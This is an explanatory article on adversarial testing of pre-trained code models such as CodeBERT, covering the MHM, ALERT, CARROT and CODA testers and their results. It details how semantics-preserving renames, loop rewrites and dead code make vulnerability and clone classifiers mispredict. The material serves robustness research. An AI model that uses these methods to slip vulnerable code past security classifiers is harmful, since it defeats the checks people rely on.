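# Black-box adversarial testing of pre-trained code models

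## What a prediction fault is and how a tester looks for one

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Software engineers use such models to classify programs, for example to flag functions that contain a security hole or to find pairs of functions that do the same job. Most of these classifiers start from a pre-trained model, a network that has learned general patterns in code from millions of functions. Engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The resulting classifiers often score well on standard test sets. Adversarial testing checks whether they stay correct when the code changes in ways that should not affect the answer.

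A tester is an automatic method for finding mistakes in a model, called the target model. It starts from a program that the model classifies correctly, the target input, and rewrites it without changing what the program does. It then runs the model on each rewritten version, or variant. The correct class is the same for every variant, so if the model outputs a different one, it has made a mistake, called a prediction fault. Papers often use the computer security terms "attack" for the tester and "adversarial example" for the variant that exposes the fault.

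A fault can be very small. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give this C function, which a fine-tuned model classifies correctly:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Renaming the parameter `buffer` to `queue` in the two places where it occurs doesn't change what the function does, but it does change the model's prediction.

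### The models under test

CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are the usual targets. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained *CodeBERT*, a network of 125 million parameters, on functions from public GitHub repositories in six languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. About 2.1 million of the functions had written documentation, and another 6.4 million had none. The training used two exercises that need no human labels. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides 15% of the tokens (the words, symbols and word fragments that make up the input), and the network predicts them from the rest. In replaced token detection, small helper models fill the hidden places with plausible substitutes, and the network marks which tokens are original. A variable's name is often a good clue to the tokens around it, so exercises like these push the network to rely on names.

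*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) started from CodeBERT's weights and added information about data flow, in the form of a graph whose nodes are the variables in a program and whose edges record where each value comes from. In `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`, so the graph shows what `v` is even though its name does not. *GraphCodeBERT* kept the masked-token exercise, dropped replaced token detection and added two exercises on the graph, predicting hidden edges and predicting which token in the code each node stands for.

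In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues had GraphCodeBERT judge whether the comment "Return sum value of an array" fits a short function. When they changed the function to return the mean, the model's probability of a match fell from 0.66 to 0.46, while the same model without data flow barely changed (0.87 to 0.86). The output should have changed here because the function's meaning did. An adversarial tester instead checks that the output stays the same when an edit preserves the code's meaning. Renaming a variable is such an edit, and it could still affect GraphCodeBERT because the model takes the names as input alongside the data-flow graph, which renaming leaves intact.

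CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that produces text from them, so it can both classify code and write it. According to *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), the encoder and decoder have 12 layers each, and the model was trained on 8.35 million code snippets. Its distinctive training task is to recover hidden identifiers, the names of variables and functions. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, but they are still used as building blocks. *CodeT5-RNN*, for example, starts from CodeT5's encoder.

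Fine-tuning turns such a network into a classifier. CodeBERT's input begins with a special marker token, and the vector the network computes at that position summarizes the whole input. Engineers attach a softmax layer, which converts the vector into one probability per class, and train the combined network on labelled examples. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and papers call that probability the model's confidence.

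### The tasks

Five classification tasks recur in the experiments. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) fine-tuned all three models on each task in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, the paper that introduced the tester CODA. The table gives each task's dataset size and the range of accuracy across the three models.

| Task | Dataset | Language | Classes | Training / validation / test examples | Accuracy |
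|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | Devign | C | 2 | 21,854 / 2,732 / 2,732 | 63.65–63.83% |
| Clone detection | BigCloneBench | Java | 2 | 90,102 / 4,000 / 4,000 | 96.97–98.08% |
| Defect prediction | CodeChef | C/C++ | 4 | 27,058 / none / 6,764 | 81.54–84.37% |
| Authorship attribution | Google Code Jam | Python | 66 | 528 / none / 132 | 89.48–92.30% |
| Functionality classification | Open Judge | C | 104 | 41,581 / none / 10,395 | 98.18–98.79% |

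In vulnerability prediction, the model predicts whether a C function contains a security flaw. For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) built the data from four open-source projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. They searched the projects' histories for security-related changes, sorted these by hand into changes that fix a vulnerability and changes that do not, and took the functions as they stood before the change. The labelling took around 600 hours of work. The version the testers use covers two of the projects.

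Across all four projects the classes are close to balanced (27,652 vulnerable functions against 31,313 others), so a model that is right 64% of the time on this task is not very far above chance. Many of its correct predictions may be correct by a narrow margin, and a small edit could change them. A high fault rate on this task is therefore weaker evidence of a good tester than the same rate on functionality classification, where the models are right more than 98% of the time.

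Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two Java snippets do the same thing. BigCloneBench is much larger than it appears from the table. According to *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023), Yang and colleagues reduced it by removing unlabelled pairs, balancing clones against non-clones and keeping a number of pairs that was practical to compute with.

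The defect data come from CodeChef, a programming contest site. Phan, Nguyen and Bui (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Control Flow Graphs for Software Defect Prediction*, collected C and C++ submissions to four contest problems and labelled each with the result of the site's check: accepted, time limit exceeded, wrong answer, runtime error or syntax error. The version in the table has four classes. The model has to predict what happens when a program runs, without running it.

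In authorship attribution, the model must name the programmer who wrote the code. The dataset comes from Google Code Jam, also a contest, and holds 660 Python files by 66 authors, about ten each. Only 132 files are for testing, so a single file shifts a success rate by nearly a percentage point. Functionality classification, which goes back to *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (Mou, Li and colleagues, 2014), sorts C programs into 104 classes by what they compute, such as sorting a list or checking for a palindrome.

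### The formal problem and its answer key

Let M be the target model and x a program with correct label y, and suppose that M(x) = y. Let E(x) be the set of all programs that obey the grammar of the programming language and behave exactly as x does, giving the same results for the same inputs. The tester has to find an x′ in E(x) such that

M(x′) ≠ y.

Tian and colleagues use this definition, in slightly different notation. It counts a prediction of any wrong class as a fault. Targeted attacks must force one particular wrong class, but when there are only two classes, this is no different because only one class can be wrong.

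The condition M(x) = y matters because, if the model were already wrong about x, a changed prediction on x′ might be a correction.

Software testers have long struggled with the oracle problem, which is that new test inputs are easy to generate but somebody has to work out the right output for each. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers, places adversarial testing of code models within metamorphic testing, an older answer to this problem. Someone testing a sine program may not know the sine of 0.3, but knows that it equals the sine of π − 0.3 and can check that the two outputs agree. With code models, the known relation is that equivalent programs belong in the same class. The human label on x therefore applies to every member of E(x), so one labelled function gives the right output for millions of tests.

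The argument holds only if the label depends on behaviour alone and the edits preserve behaviour. The first assumption is reasonable for vulnerabilities, clones and functionality. It is weaker for authorship, because an author's naming and layout habits are much of the evidence, and a tester that rewrites them may remove what made the program recognisable. The second assumption needs to be checked in each case.

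### Why methods for images do not carry over

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can slightly raise or lower each pixel's value. The gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each input number, shows which way to adjust all the pixels at once. The result is still an image and may look the same to a person.

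Code has no such small steps. There is no name one hundredth of the way from `array` to `list`, and a program with a few characters altered at random will usually not compile. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, found a way to use gradients all the same. Their method, DAMP, represents a variable's name as a long vector v with one position for each name in the model's vocabulary, a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. It computes the gradient of the model's loss J with respect to this vector, for a wrong class y_bad that the attacker has chosen, and takes a step:

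v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, x, y_bad)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and η is the step size. The vector v′ no longer corresponds to any one name, so DAMP renames the variable to the name at the largest entry of v′, checks the model's prediction and repeats if necessary.

In one example, a model that predicts names for Java methods gave a sorting function the correct name, `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. After DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. Across three neural architectures and two languages, Yefet and colleagues made models predict a specific wrong class they had chosen in up to 89% of cases, and any wrong class in up to 94%. These older models lacked the large-scale pre-training of CodeBERT and its successors, and DAMP had access to their internals.

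### Three families of edit

Testers draw their edits from three families. This C function adds up an array:

```c
int total(int a[], int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        s += a[i];
    }
    return s;
}
```

Renaming replaces the names of variables and leaves everything else alone:

```c
int total(int prices[], int len) {
    int k = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {
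        k += prices[i];
    }
    return k;
}
```

The new name must be legal in the language and not clash with a name already in the function. Testers such as the one by Yang and colleagues rename only local variables, because code outside the function may use the other names.

Structural rewriting keeps the names and expresses the computation differently. Here a `while` loop takes the place of the `for` loop, and the shorthand `+=` and `++` give way to full assignments:

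```c
int total(int a[], int n) {
    int s = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        s = s + a[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return s;
}
```

Tian and colleagues use 20 such rules, which cover loops, branches, arithmetic and replacing constants with variables. Du and colleagues list others from the literature, such as swapping two independent statements and turning a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements.

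Dead code insertion adds statements that never run or whose results nothing uses:

```c
int total(int a[], int n) {
    int s = 0;
    int unused = 7;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        s += a[i];
    }
    if (0) { s = -1; }
    return s;
}
```

Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and dead code because a tool can apply both safely without analysing the program, whereas reordering statements requires proof that the order does not matter. But a developer would wonder why the dead code was there, and the more of it a tester adds, the less the variant resembles anything a person would write.

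### Why the search is hard

The function above has four variables. Take one with five, and give the tester a pool of 60 candidate names for each. Every variable can keep its name or take one of 60 others, so it has 61 options, and the function has

61⁵ = 844,596,301

versions, one of which is the original. (The count falls somewhat if the pools overlap, since two variables cannot share a name.) Each test of a variant costs one query, that is, one run of the target model. At 100 queries a second, trying them all would take about 98 days, for one function out of a test set of thousands. Structural edits multiply the number further. Three places in the code with two equivalent forms each would bring it to nearly 6.8 billion.

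A tester can use fewer queries by changing one name at a time. There are only 5 × 60 = 300 single renames, and a greedy search can try the 60 candidates for one variable, keep whichever lowers the model's confidence in the correct class the most, and go on to the next. It finishes within 300 queries, but it can miss effective combinations because the effects of edits do not simply add up. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Renaming `a` alone raises it to 0.92 and renaming `n` alone raises it to 0.91, but renaming both lowers it to 0.40. A greedy search that accepts only improvements will reject each rename and never reach the pair. It has stopped at a local optimum, a variant that no single further edit improves although better ones exist. Testers differ largely in how they try to get past local optima without using too many queries.

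### What the papers measure

The main measure is the success rate:

success rate = target inputs on which the tester finds a fault ÷ all target inputs

Only programs that the model classifies correctly count as target inputs. CodeBERT is 63.76% accurate on vulnerability prediction, so about 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions qualify. Two models with different accuracies are therefore tested on somewhat different sets of programs, even on the same task. A tester with a success rate of 50% would find faults on half of CodeBERT's target inputs, so the model would be right under attack on only 32% of the whole test set. Tian and colleagues call the success rate the rate of revealed faults. They count at most one fault for each target input because, they argue, further variants of the same program tend to expose the same fault.

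A tester can also weaken a prediction without changing it. The confidence drop measures this as the probability of the correct class on the target input minus the lowest probability of that class on any variant the tester generated, or zero if no variant lowered it. If the model's confidence in the correct class falls from 0.96 to 0.58 in a task with two classes, the drop is 0.38 and there is no fault. Drops are hard to compare across tasks because a fall to 0.40 always means a fault with two classes, but with 104 classes the correct one may still be the most probable, since the others share the remaining 0.60.

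The other two measures, the average number of queries per target input and the running time, show how efficient a method is. Running time depends on the hardware, unlike the query count, but it also includes the tester's own work, such as generating candidate names. Tian and colleagues regard running the target model as the most demanding part of testing. The average query count can mislead, because a tester normally stops at its first fault and otherwise continues until it has no options left. A method that fails often can look inefficient for that reason alone, and one with few edits to try can look efficient.

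### What the tester has access to

Testers also differ in the access they need. DAMP needs white-box access because it uses gradients, which require the weights of the model or at least of a similar one. Du and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this requirement. Companies usually offer their models through an interface that returns only outputs, and a gradient method tends to fit one architecture and generalise poorly to others. Only the second reason applies to a team testing its own model, since it has the weights.

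In the black-box setting, the tester submits a program and receives an output, usually the probability of each class. The tester can use these probabilities to guide the search because they show whether each edit has brought the model closer to a mistake. If the tester receives only the label, an edit that lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 looks the same as one that has no effect, so the search has little to guide it until the label changes.

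Many testers described as black-box use more than the target model's outputs. ALERT, by Yang and colleagues, uses the public pre-trained model from which the target was fine-tuned to generate names that suit the context. CODA takes its edits from the target model's training data. Neither method accesses the target's weights, but an outsider might not know which base model a company started from and would seldom have the company's training set. A higher success rate may therefore partly reflect better information as well as better search.

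The distinction between white-box and black-box access is also not absolute. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker who can obtain only labels could collect enough of them to train an imitation of the target, compute gradients on the imitation, and try the resulting variants on the real model. Collecting the labels takes additional queries before the search begins.

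## ALERT and its forerunners: renaming variables by watching the model's confidence

MHM, CARROT and ALERT, which appeared between 2020 and 2022, all search for adversarial examples by measuring how each edit changes the model's confidence in the right answer. Papers on later methods usually use at least one of them as a baseline. The three differ mostly in where they get new names and in how they handle a rename that raises the model's confidence in the right answer.

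### MHM: a random walk through names

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats the search as a sampling problem. Its tester, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), makes random renames one after another and is more likely to keep those that worsen the model's predictions. The rule for keeping or undoing a rename comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to sample from distributions too large to list in full.

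Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to the correct class on program x. MHM aims to visit each valid variant in proportion to 1 − p(x), the probability left over for all the wrong classes together. One iteration goes like this:

1. MHM picks one of the variables or functions that the program declares, each with equal chance.
2. It picks a new name at random from a set of candidates taken from a fixed vocabulary. The name must be legal, and the program must not already declare it.
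3. It makes the rename, queries the model on the resulting variant x′ and computes

α = (1 − p(x′)) / (1 − p(x)).

If α is 1 or more, MHM keeps the rename. If α is smaller, MHM keeps the rename with probability α and otherwise goes back to x. (The full formula also compares the chance of proposing this rename with the chance of proposing its reverse. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as equal, because MHM draws names uniformly, and the term drops out.)

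MHM can leave a local optimum because it sometimes keeps a bad rename. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct class 0.90, renaming `a` raises that to 0.92, and renaming both `a` and `n` lowers it to 0.40. The first rename has an α of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, so MHM keeps it four times in five. The second rename then has an α of 0.60/0.08 = 7.5, so MHM always keeps it. A greedy search would have rejected the first rename. However, nothing guides MHM towards this pair. With five variables and 60 candidate names for each, MHM has a 1 in 300 chance of proposing any particular rename in a given iteration.

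Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on functionality classification with two models older than CodeBERT. The first, an LSTM that reads code as a sequence of tokens, had 92.9% accuracy. The second, ASTNN, reads the program's syntax tree and had 98.2% accuracy. Of 1,000 programs that each model had classified correctly, MHM made the LSTM misclassify 71.3% and ASTNN 92.1%. The more accurate model was easier to fool, so test accuracy is not a reliable guide to how well a model handles renaming.

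They also ran GeneticAttack, a tester built for English sentences, which swaps words without regard for the rules of a programming language. It changed the LSTM's answer on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the altered texts were still valid code, compared with all of MHM's variants. GeneticAttack's true success rate was therefore 10.3%.

One successful variant renamed `sushu` to `maxindex`. *Sushu* is romanised Chinese for "prime number", and in this dataset the name correlates strongly with what the program does, so a model can score well by relying on it. Zhang and colleagues call such a clue a non-robust feature because it predicts the class on ordinary test data but not once the variable is renamed.

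### CARROT: hill climbing with gradients

CARROT, from 2022, replaces the random walk with hill climbing. Hill climbing checks variants one edit away from the current program, moves to one on which the model does worse, and repeats until no neighbouring variant makes the model do worse still. According to Tian and colleagues, CARROT edits programs by renaming identifiers and inserting dead code, and uses both gradients and changes in the model's predictions to guide its search.

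A gradient helps here because it gives a cheap forecast of what a rename will do. The network represents each name as a vector, its embedding. If g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the embedding at some position, then swapping the old name for a new one changes the loss by roughly

g · (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two names. A tester can work this out for thousands of names after a single gradient computation and then query the model only on the most promising few. It still has to make those queries, because the formula is accurate for small steps and a change of name is a large one.

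Computing g requires the model's weights, so CARROT is not strictly a black-box tester. Tian and colleagues still use it as a baseline for CODA, which needs no gradients, so the comparison gives CARROT somewhat more access to the model.

Dead code makes CARROT's search space open-ended, because a program has a fixed number of variables to rename but a tester can always add another unused statement. A tester that adds dead code whenever renaming fails will also produce the strangest code for the programs on which the model is most robust.

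The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes a second part of the CARROT work, a measure of robustness built on the tester. A search can miss faults that exist, so the share of programs on which the tester finds none is only an upper limit on the model's robustness. A better search lowers that limit. The survey reports that CARROT's estimates were significantly tighter than those from random edits or from MHM.

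### Where ALERT gets its names

MHM gives every legal name the same chance, so its choices can be odd. On the C function `buffer_empty` shown earlier, it fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues point out that no developer would accept this. They also suspect that very long names have an unfair effect, because the model splits them into many sub-tokens (word fragments), which may shift its output regardless of what the names mean.

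ALERT, a tester for code models, gets candidate variable names from a pre-trained model. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were both trained to predict hidden tokens, so either can list the tokens most likely to replace a variable's name, given the surrounding code. A name such as `index2dict` consists of three sub-tokens, `index`, `2` and `dict`. ALERT gets a ranked list for each sub-token and combines the entries into whole names.

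A name can fit its surroundings and still mean something quite different from the original. In `return buffer->offset == 0`, the name `file` might fit as well as `queue` does. ALERT therefore ranks the candidates a second time by contextual embedding, the vector that the pre-trained model computes for a token in its particular surroundings. It puts a candidate in place, reads off the vectors of its sub-tokens and joins them into one long vector v′. It then compares v′ with the vector v of the original name by cosine similarity,

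cos(v, v′) = (v · v′) / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and lower the further they diverge.

In the experiments, ALERT generated 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and kept the 30 most similar. It then merged the lists from all the occurrences and removed duplicates, reserved words and illegal names. A variable that occurs four times can have up to 120 candidates. This process requires no queries to the target model, since it uses only the public pre-trained model.

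### Which variable to rename first

ALERT next decides on an order. It hides one occurrence of a variable behind a marker for an unknown token, queries the target model and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. With x₋ᵢ for the program in which position i is hidden, the importance of that position is

ISᵢ = p(x) − p(x₋ᵢ),

and the importance of a variable is the sum of ISᵢ over every place where it occurs. Frequent variables tend to come out ahead, which makes sense because a rename changes all the occurrences at once. Yang and colleagues compare the score to the gradient in a white-box attack: it shows where the model is sensitive, but at the price of one query per occurrence.

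Here is a function with three variables:

```c
int mean(int sum, int count) {
    int result = sum / count;
    return result;
}
```

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Hiding `sum` in the first line lowers the probability to 0.84, and hiding it in the division instead lowers the probability to 0.80. The importance of `sum` is the total of these drops, 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. If `count` scores 0.05 and `result` 0.03, ALERT tries renaming `sum` first.

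ALERT tries all the candidates for `sum` and queries the model on each. If one of them changes the predicted class, the search ends. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the name that gives the correct class the lowest probability and goes on to the next variable. Suppose it picks `total`, which lowers the probability to 0.72, then renames `count` to `size` (0.61) and `result` to `value` (0.55). It has now run out of variables, and the model still predicts the correct class.

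A fault may still exist. Suppose that renaming `sum` to `acc` lowers the probability only to 0.78, so the greedy search chose `total` instead. Combined with `size` and `value`, however, `acc` would have lowered the probability to 0.43 and made the model wrong. The greedy search cannot find this combination because it never goes back to a variable it has already renamed.

### The genetic algorithm

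When the greedy search fails, ALERT turns to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of partial solutions and recombines them. A gene pairs a variable with its new name, such as `sum: total`. A chromosome is a list with one gene for each variable, so it describes a complete variant of the program. The population is the set of chromosomes that ALERT currently keeps, and its size always equals the number of variables in the program.

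Each chromosome in the first population changes one variable to the name that the greedy search chose for it and leaves the others alone. ALERT then produces new chromosomes by crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two chromosomes at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation picks a random gene in one chromosome and gives that variable another name, drawn at random from its candidates.

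The fitness of a chromosome is the drop in probability that its variant causes, p(x) − p(x′). After each round, ALERT pools the new chromosomes with the old ones and keeps only the fittest. The table uses invented probabilities to follow the example through two rounds of crossover and a mutation.

| Chromosome | Names for `sum`, `count`, `result` | Where it comes from | Probability of correct class | Fitness |
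|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `total`, `count`, `result` | first population | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| B | `sum`, `size`, `result` | first population | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| C | `sum`, `count`, `value` | first population | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| D | `total`, `size`, `result` | crossover of A and B, cut after the first gene | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| E | `total`, `count`, `value` | crossover of A and C, cut after the first gene | 0.66 | 0.24 |
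| F | `total`, `size`, `value` | crossover of D and E, cut after the second gene | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| G | `acc`, `size`, `value` | mutation of F | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Chromosome F is the point at which the greedy search gave up. One mutation of its first gene produces G and the fault.

In the experiments, each round produced 64 new chromosomes, each by crossover with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise by mutation. The search ran for at most ten rounds or five times the number of variables, whichever was larger. With three variables, 64 new chromosomes and three old ones compete for three places in every round. Such strict selection is unlikely to keep a variant that looks poor now but would lead to a better one later, so the genetic algorithm can also get stuck, though less easily than the greedy search.

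### ALERT's own results

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, clone detection and authorship attribution. They ran ALERT on the test programs that had at least one local variable and that the models classified correctly. Their baseline was a version of MHM modified to choose from ALERT's candidate names. They capped MHM at 100 iterations after a trial on 5% of the vulnerability data, in which more than 95% of its successes came before that point. The table gives the success rates.

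| Task | Model | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
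| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

Both testers drew on the same names, so the gap between them comes from the search. The greedy stage alone beat MHM by an average of 9 points for CodeBERT and 12 for GraphCodeBERT. This is decent evidence for trying the important variables first and keeping the best name for each, at least against an MHM with a limit on its iterations. The comparison did not test the original MHM, which could choose names freely, and a tester allowed to use names as strange as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` could well find more faults.

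GraphCodeBERT also takes a data-flow graph as input, but this did not consistently protect it from attack. It was much harder to fool than CodeBERT on clone detection and much easier on the other two tasks. The attacks succeeded most often on vulnerability prediction, where the models' low accuracy may make faults easy to find.

The authorship figures come from very few programs. All six percentages are consistent with a set of 109 target programs, so the genetic algorithm's increase from 46.79% to 61.47% on GraphCodeBERT is a difference of 16 programs, and its increase on CodeBERT is a difference of six.

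Yang and colleagues tested whether the new names look natural by showing variants of 100 C functions to four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience. For each function, the participants saw one variant from ALERT, one from the original MHM and one from MHM with ALERT's names, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

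ALERT's variants averaged 3.95 for naturalness, while the original MHM's averaged about 2 (the paper gives 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another). MHM with ALERT's names scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so the naturalness comes almost entirely from the candidate names rather than the search. The ratings describe fairly easy cases, because the functions had at most 200 tokens and all three methods had made the model err on every one. A long function in which ALERT had to rename everything might have been rated less natural.

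### Local optima and the cost of queries

Later work addresses two weaknesses of these testers. The first is that their choice of each edit depends on how the last one changed the model's output, which leads them into local optima. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their greedy stage and added the genetic algorithm for that reason. Tian and colleagues make the same criticism of MHM, CARROT and ALERT, although it fits MHM less well because MHM can accept a step in the wrong direction.

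Tian and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that CodeBERT classifies correctly. Neither CARROT nor ALERT can make CodeBERT misclassify it, but their own tester, CODA, finds a variant that CodeBERT classifies as a palindrome checker with a probability of 90.88%. They attribute the two failures to local optima. But CODA's variant renames two variables and also turns `for` loops into `while` loops, and neither CARROT nor ALERT has an edit that changes a loop, so no amount of searching would have led them to it. The example shows that the two tools lack edits at least as clearly as it shows that their searches got stuck in local optima.

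The second weakness is the number of queries. Yang and colleagues report that ALERT's greedy stage alone made 82.57% fewer queries than MHM with the same names, and the complete ALERT 49.62% fewer. Adding the genetic algorithm therefore nearly tripled the number of queries, from about 17 to about 50 for every 100 made by MHM. It raised the average success rate by 4.8 points on CodeBERT and 6.6 on GraphCodeBERT.

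The upper limit on queries grows quickly with the size of the program. With three variables, the genetic algorithm can run for 15 rounds of 64 variants, or 960 queries. With 20 variables, it can run for 100 rounds, or 6,400 queries. The importance scores and the greedy search require additional queries.

Most of this effort goes into programs on which ALERT fails anyway. In clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, the greedy search found no fault in about 93% of the target inputs, and the genetic algorithm then found one in only about 1.3% of those. It did far better on authorship with the same model, finding faults in 16 of the 58 remaining files. A tester can't know beforehand whether the genetic algorithm is likely to succeed on a program, so it runs the full search either way. For this reason, *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023), which introduced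 a tester called RNNS, counts queries alongside success rates. It uses MHM and ALERT as baselines.

### Is ALERT a black-box tester?

Yang and colleagues call ALERT a black-box attack because it does not access the target's weights. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, reject the label. To use ALERT, an attacker must know which pre-trained model the target was built on and be able to obtain that model's token predictions and embeddings. They call this grey-box access, between black-box and white-box, and argue that someone attacking a model on a remote server would not have it.

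Dipongkor and colleagues could run ALERT on only five of the seven models in their study. The other two, DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, were not pre-trained with masked language modelling, which ALERT depends on for its candidate names. On the five models, ALERT had an average success rate of 72%, compared with 21% for Dipongkor and colleagues' own method, which prompted GPT-4 to change the style of the names. They attribute the difference to ALERT's inside knowledge of the model and to the importance scores that determine which variable it renames first.

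The comparison probably cannot show this. GPT-4 rewrote each program once per prompt and got no feedback from the target model, while ALERT could try dozens of names for each variable and keep whichever worked best. Much of the gap may come from comparing a guided search with a single unguided attempt. Moreover, the importance scores need only the target's output probabilities, which a black-box tester is normally allowed to see.

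How much the objection matters depends on who does the testing. A team testing its own model has everything ALERT requires. An outsider is in nearly the same position if the owner has named the base model, since anyone can download CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT.

If the owner hasn't disclosed the base model, the outsider could still take candidate names from any public model that fills in hidden tokens, because the target accepts any valid variable name. For example, CodeBERT could supply names for a test of Code Llama, with a neutral name in place of the unknown-token marker. Such names might fool the target less often than names from its own base model, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Dipongkor and colleagues measured the difference.

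An interface that returns only the predicted label is a more serious obstacle, because ALERT's importance scores, greedy choices and fitness values all depend on the model's probabilities. The GPT-4 renames still work in that setting because they don't rely on probabilities.

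## CODA's method: taking edits from similar programs that the model labels differently

CODA, like the GPT-4 renames, can do most of its work without the model's probabilities. It uses them once, on the original program, to find which wrong class the model ranks second. After that it needs only the predicted class of each variant, because it takes its edits from training programs of that second class and does not measure how much each edit helps. Tian and colleagues presented the method in September 2023 at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering. Their contribution is the way CODA chooses edits, and they do not claim that the edits themselves are new.

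### The central idea

Tian and colleagues explain the idea with the sorting function on which CARROT and ALERT find no fault. It is a C function that sorts an array by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. In outline, it looks like this:

```c
void f1(int a[], int n) {
  int i, j, k;
  for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    // go through the part that is not yet sorted
    for (j = 0; j < n - i - 1; j++) {
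      // swap a[j] with its right-hand neighbour if it is larger,
      // using k to hold one of the values
    }
  }
}
```

This is the target input. The CodeBERT classifier for functionality classification correctly labels it a sort, with a probability of 96.52%. The second function, again in outline, comes from the training set:

```c
int f2(int t[], int len) {
  int i = 0, j = 0;
  while (len != 0) {
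    // move the last digit of len into t[i]
    i = i + 1;
  }
  while (j < i) {
    // stop and return 0 if t[j] differs from the digit
    // at the same distance from the other end
    j = j + 1;
  }
  return 1;
}
```

The program splits a number into its decimal digits, stores them in an array and returns 1 if they read the same in both directions. The model correctly labels it a palindrome checker, with a probability of 99.98%.

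If someone rewrote `f1` step by step until it became `f2`, the model's prediction would change at some point. Some steps, such as removing the swap, would change what the function does. Others, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or renaming the array from `a` to `t`, would leave its behavior the same. CODA makes only this second kind of change and checks whether that is enough to change the prediction.

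Tian and colleagues describe `f2` as an invalid adversarial example for `f1`. The model predicts a different label for `f2`, as a tester wants, but that label is correct because `f2` does a different job. They reason that the differences between the two programs show how to build a valid example.

This reasoning has a gap, because all the differences together change the prediction, but the harmless ones might contribute nothing. If a model judged programs purely by what they compute, giving a sorting function the loops and names of a palindrome checker would not change its prediction. MHM's success in removing the telltale name `sushu` had already suggested that code models do not work this way. CODA exploits the same weakness by adding features that the model may associate with a wrong class.

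### Choosing the reference inputs

The programs that supply the edits are called reference inputs. To find them, CODA first picks a class. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the target model gives to class c on the target input x, and let y be the correct class. CODA picks the most probable of the wrong classes:

c₂ = argmax p(c | x), over all classes c ≠ y.

CODA takes references from the second most probable class because it assumes the prediction is more likely to move there than to any other class. For `f2` to qualify as a reference for `f1`, palindrome checking must have been the second most probable class for `f1`. Its probability can have been no more than 3.48%, since the model gave sorting 96.52%. In a task with two classes, references always come from the other class, so the references for a vulnerable function are functions without a vulnerability, and vice versa.

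CODA then gathers the training programs of class c₂ that the model classifies correctly. Tian and colleagues use the training set because it has many programs of each class and the model was trained on all of them. They leave out misclassified programs to avoid noise. For example, a palindrome checker that the model labels as something else would be a poor guide to what the model associates with palindromes.

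Next, CODA draws U = 256 of these programs at random and keeps the N = 64 that are most similar to the target input. Before comparing them, it replaces every identifier with the same placeholder. For example, if the placeholder is an underscore, `a[j] > a[j + 1]` becomes `_[_] > _[_ + 1]`. CodeBERT then converts each program into a vector, and CODA ranks the programs by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the target input's vector.

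CODA hides the names because programmers choose them so freely that they would make most pairs of programs look unrelated. It ranks programs to find ones with a similar structure, which differ from the target in fewer ways and so leave fewer edits to try. A single reference might lack the one edit that works, so CODA keeps 64 as a compromise between limiting the number of edits and including one that works.

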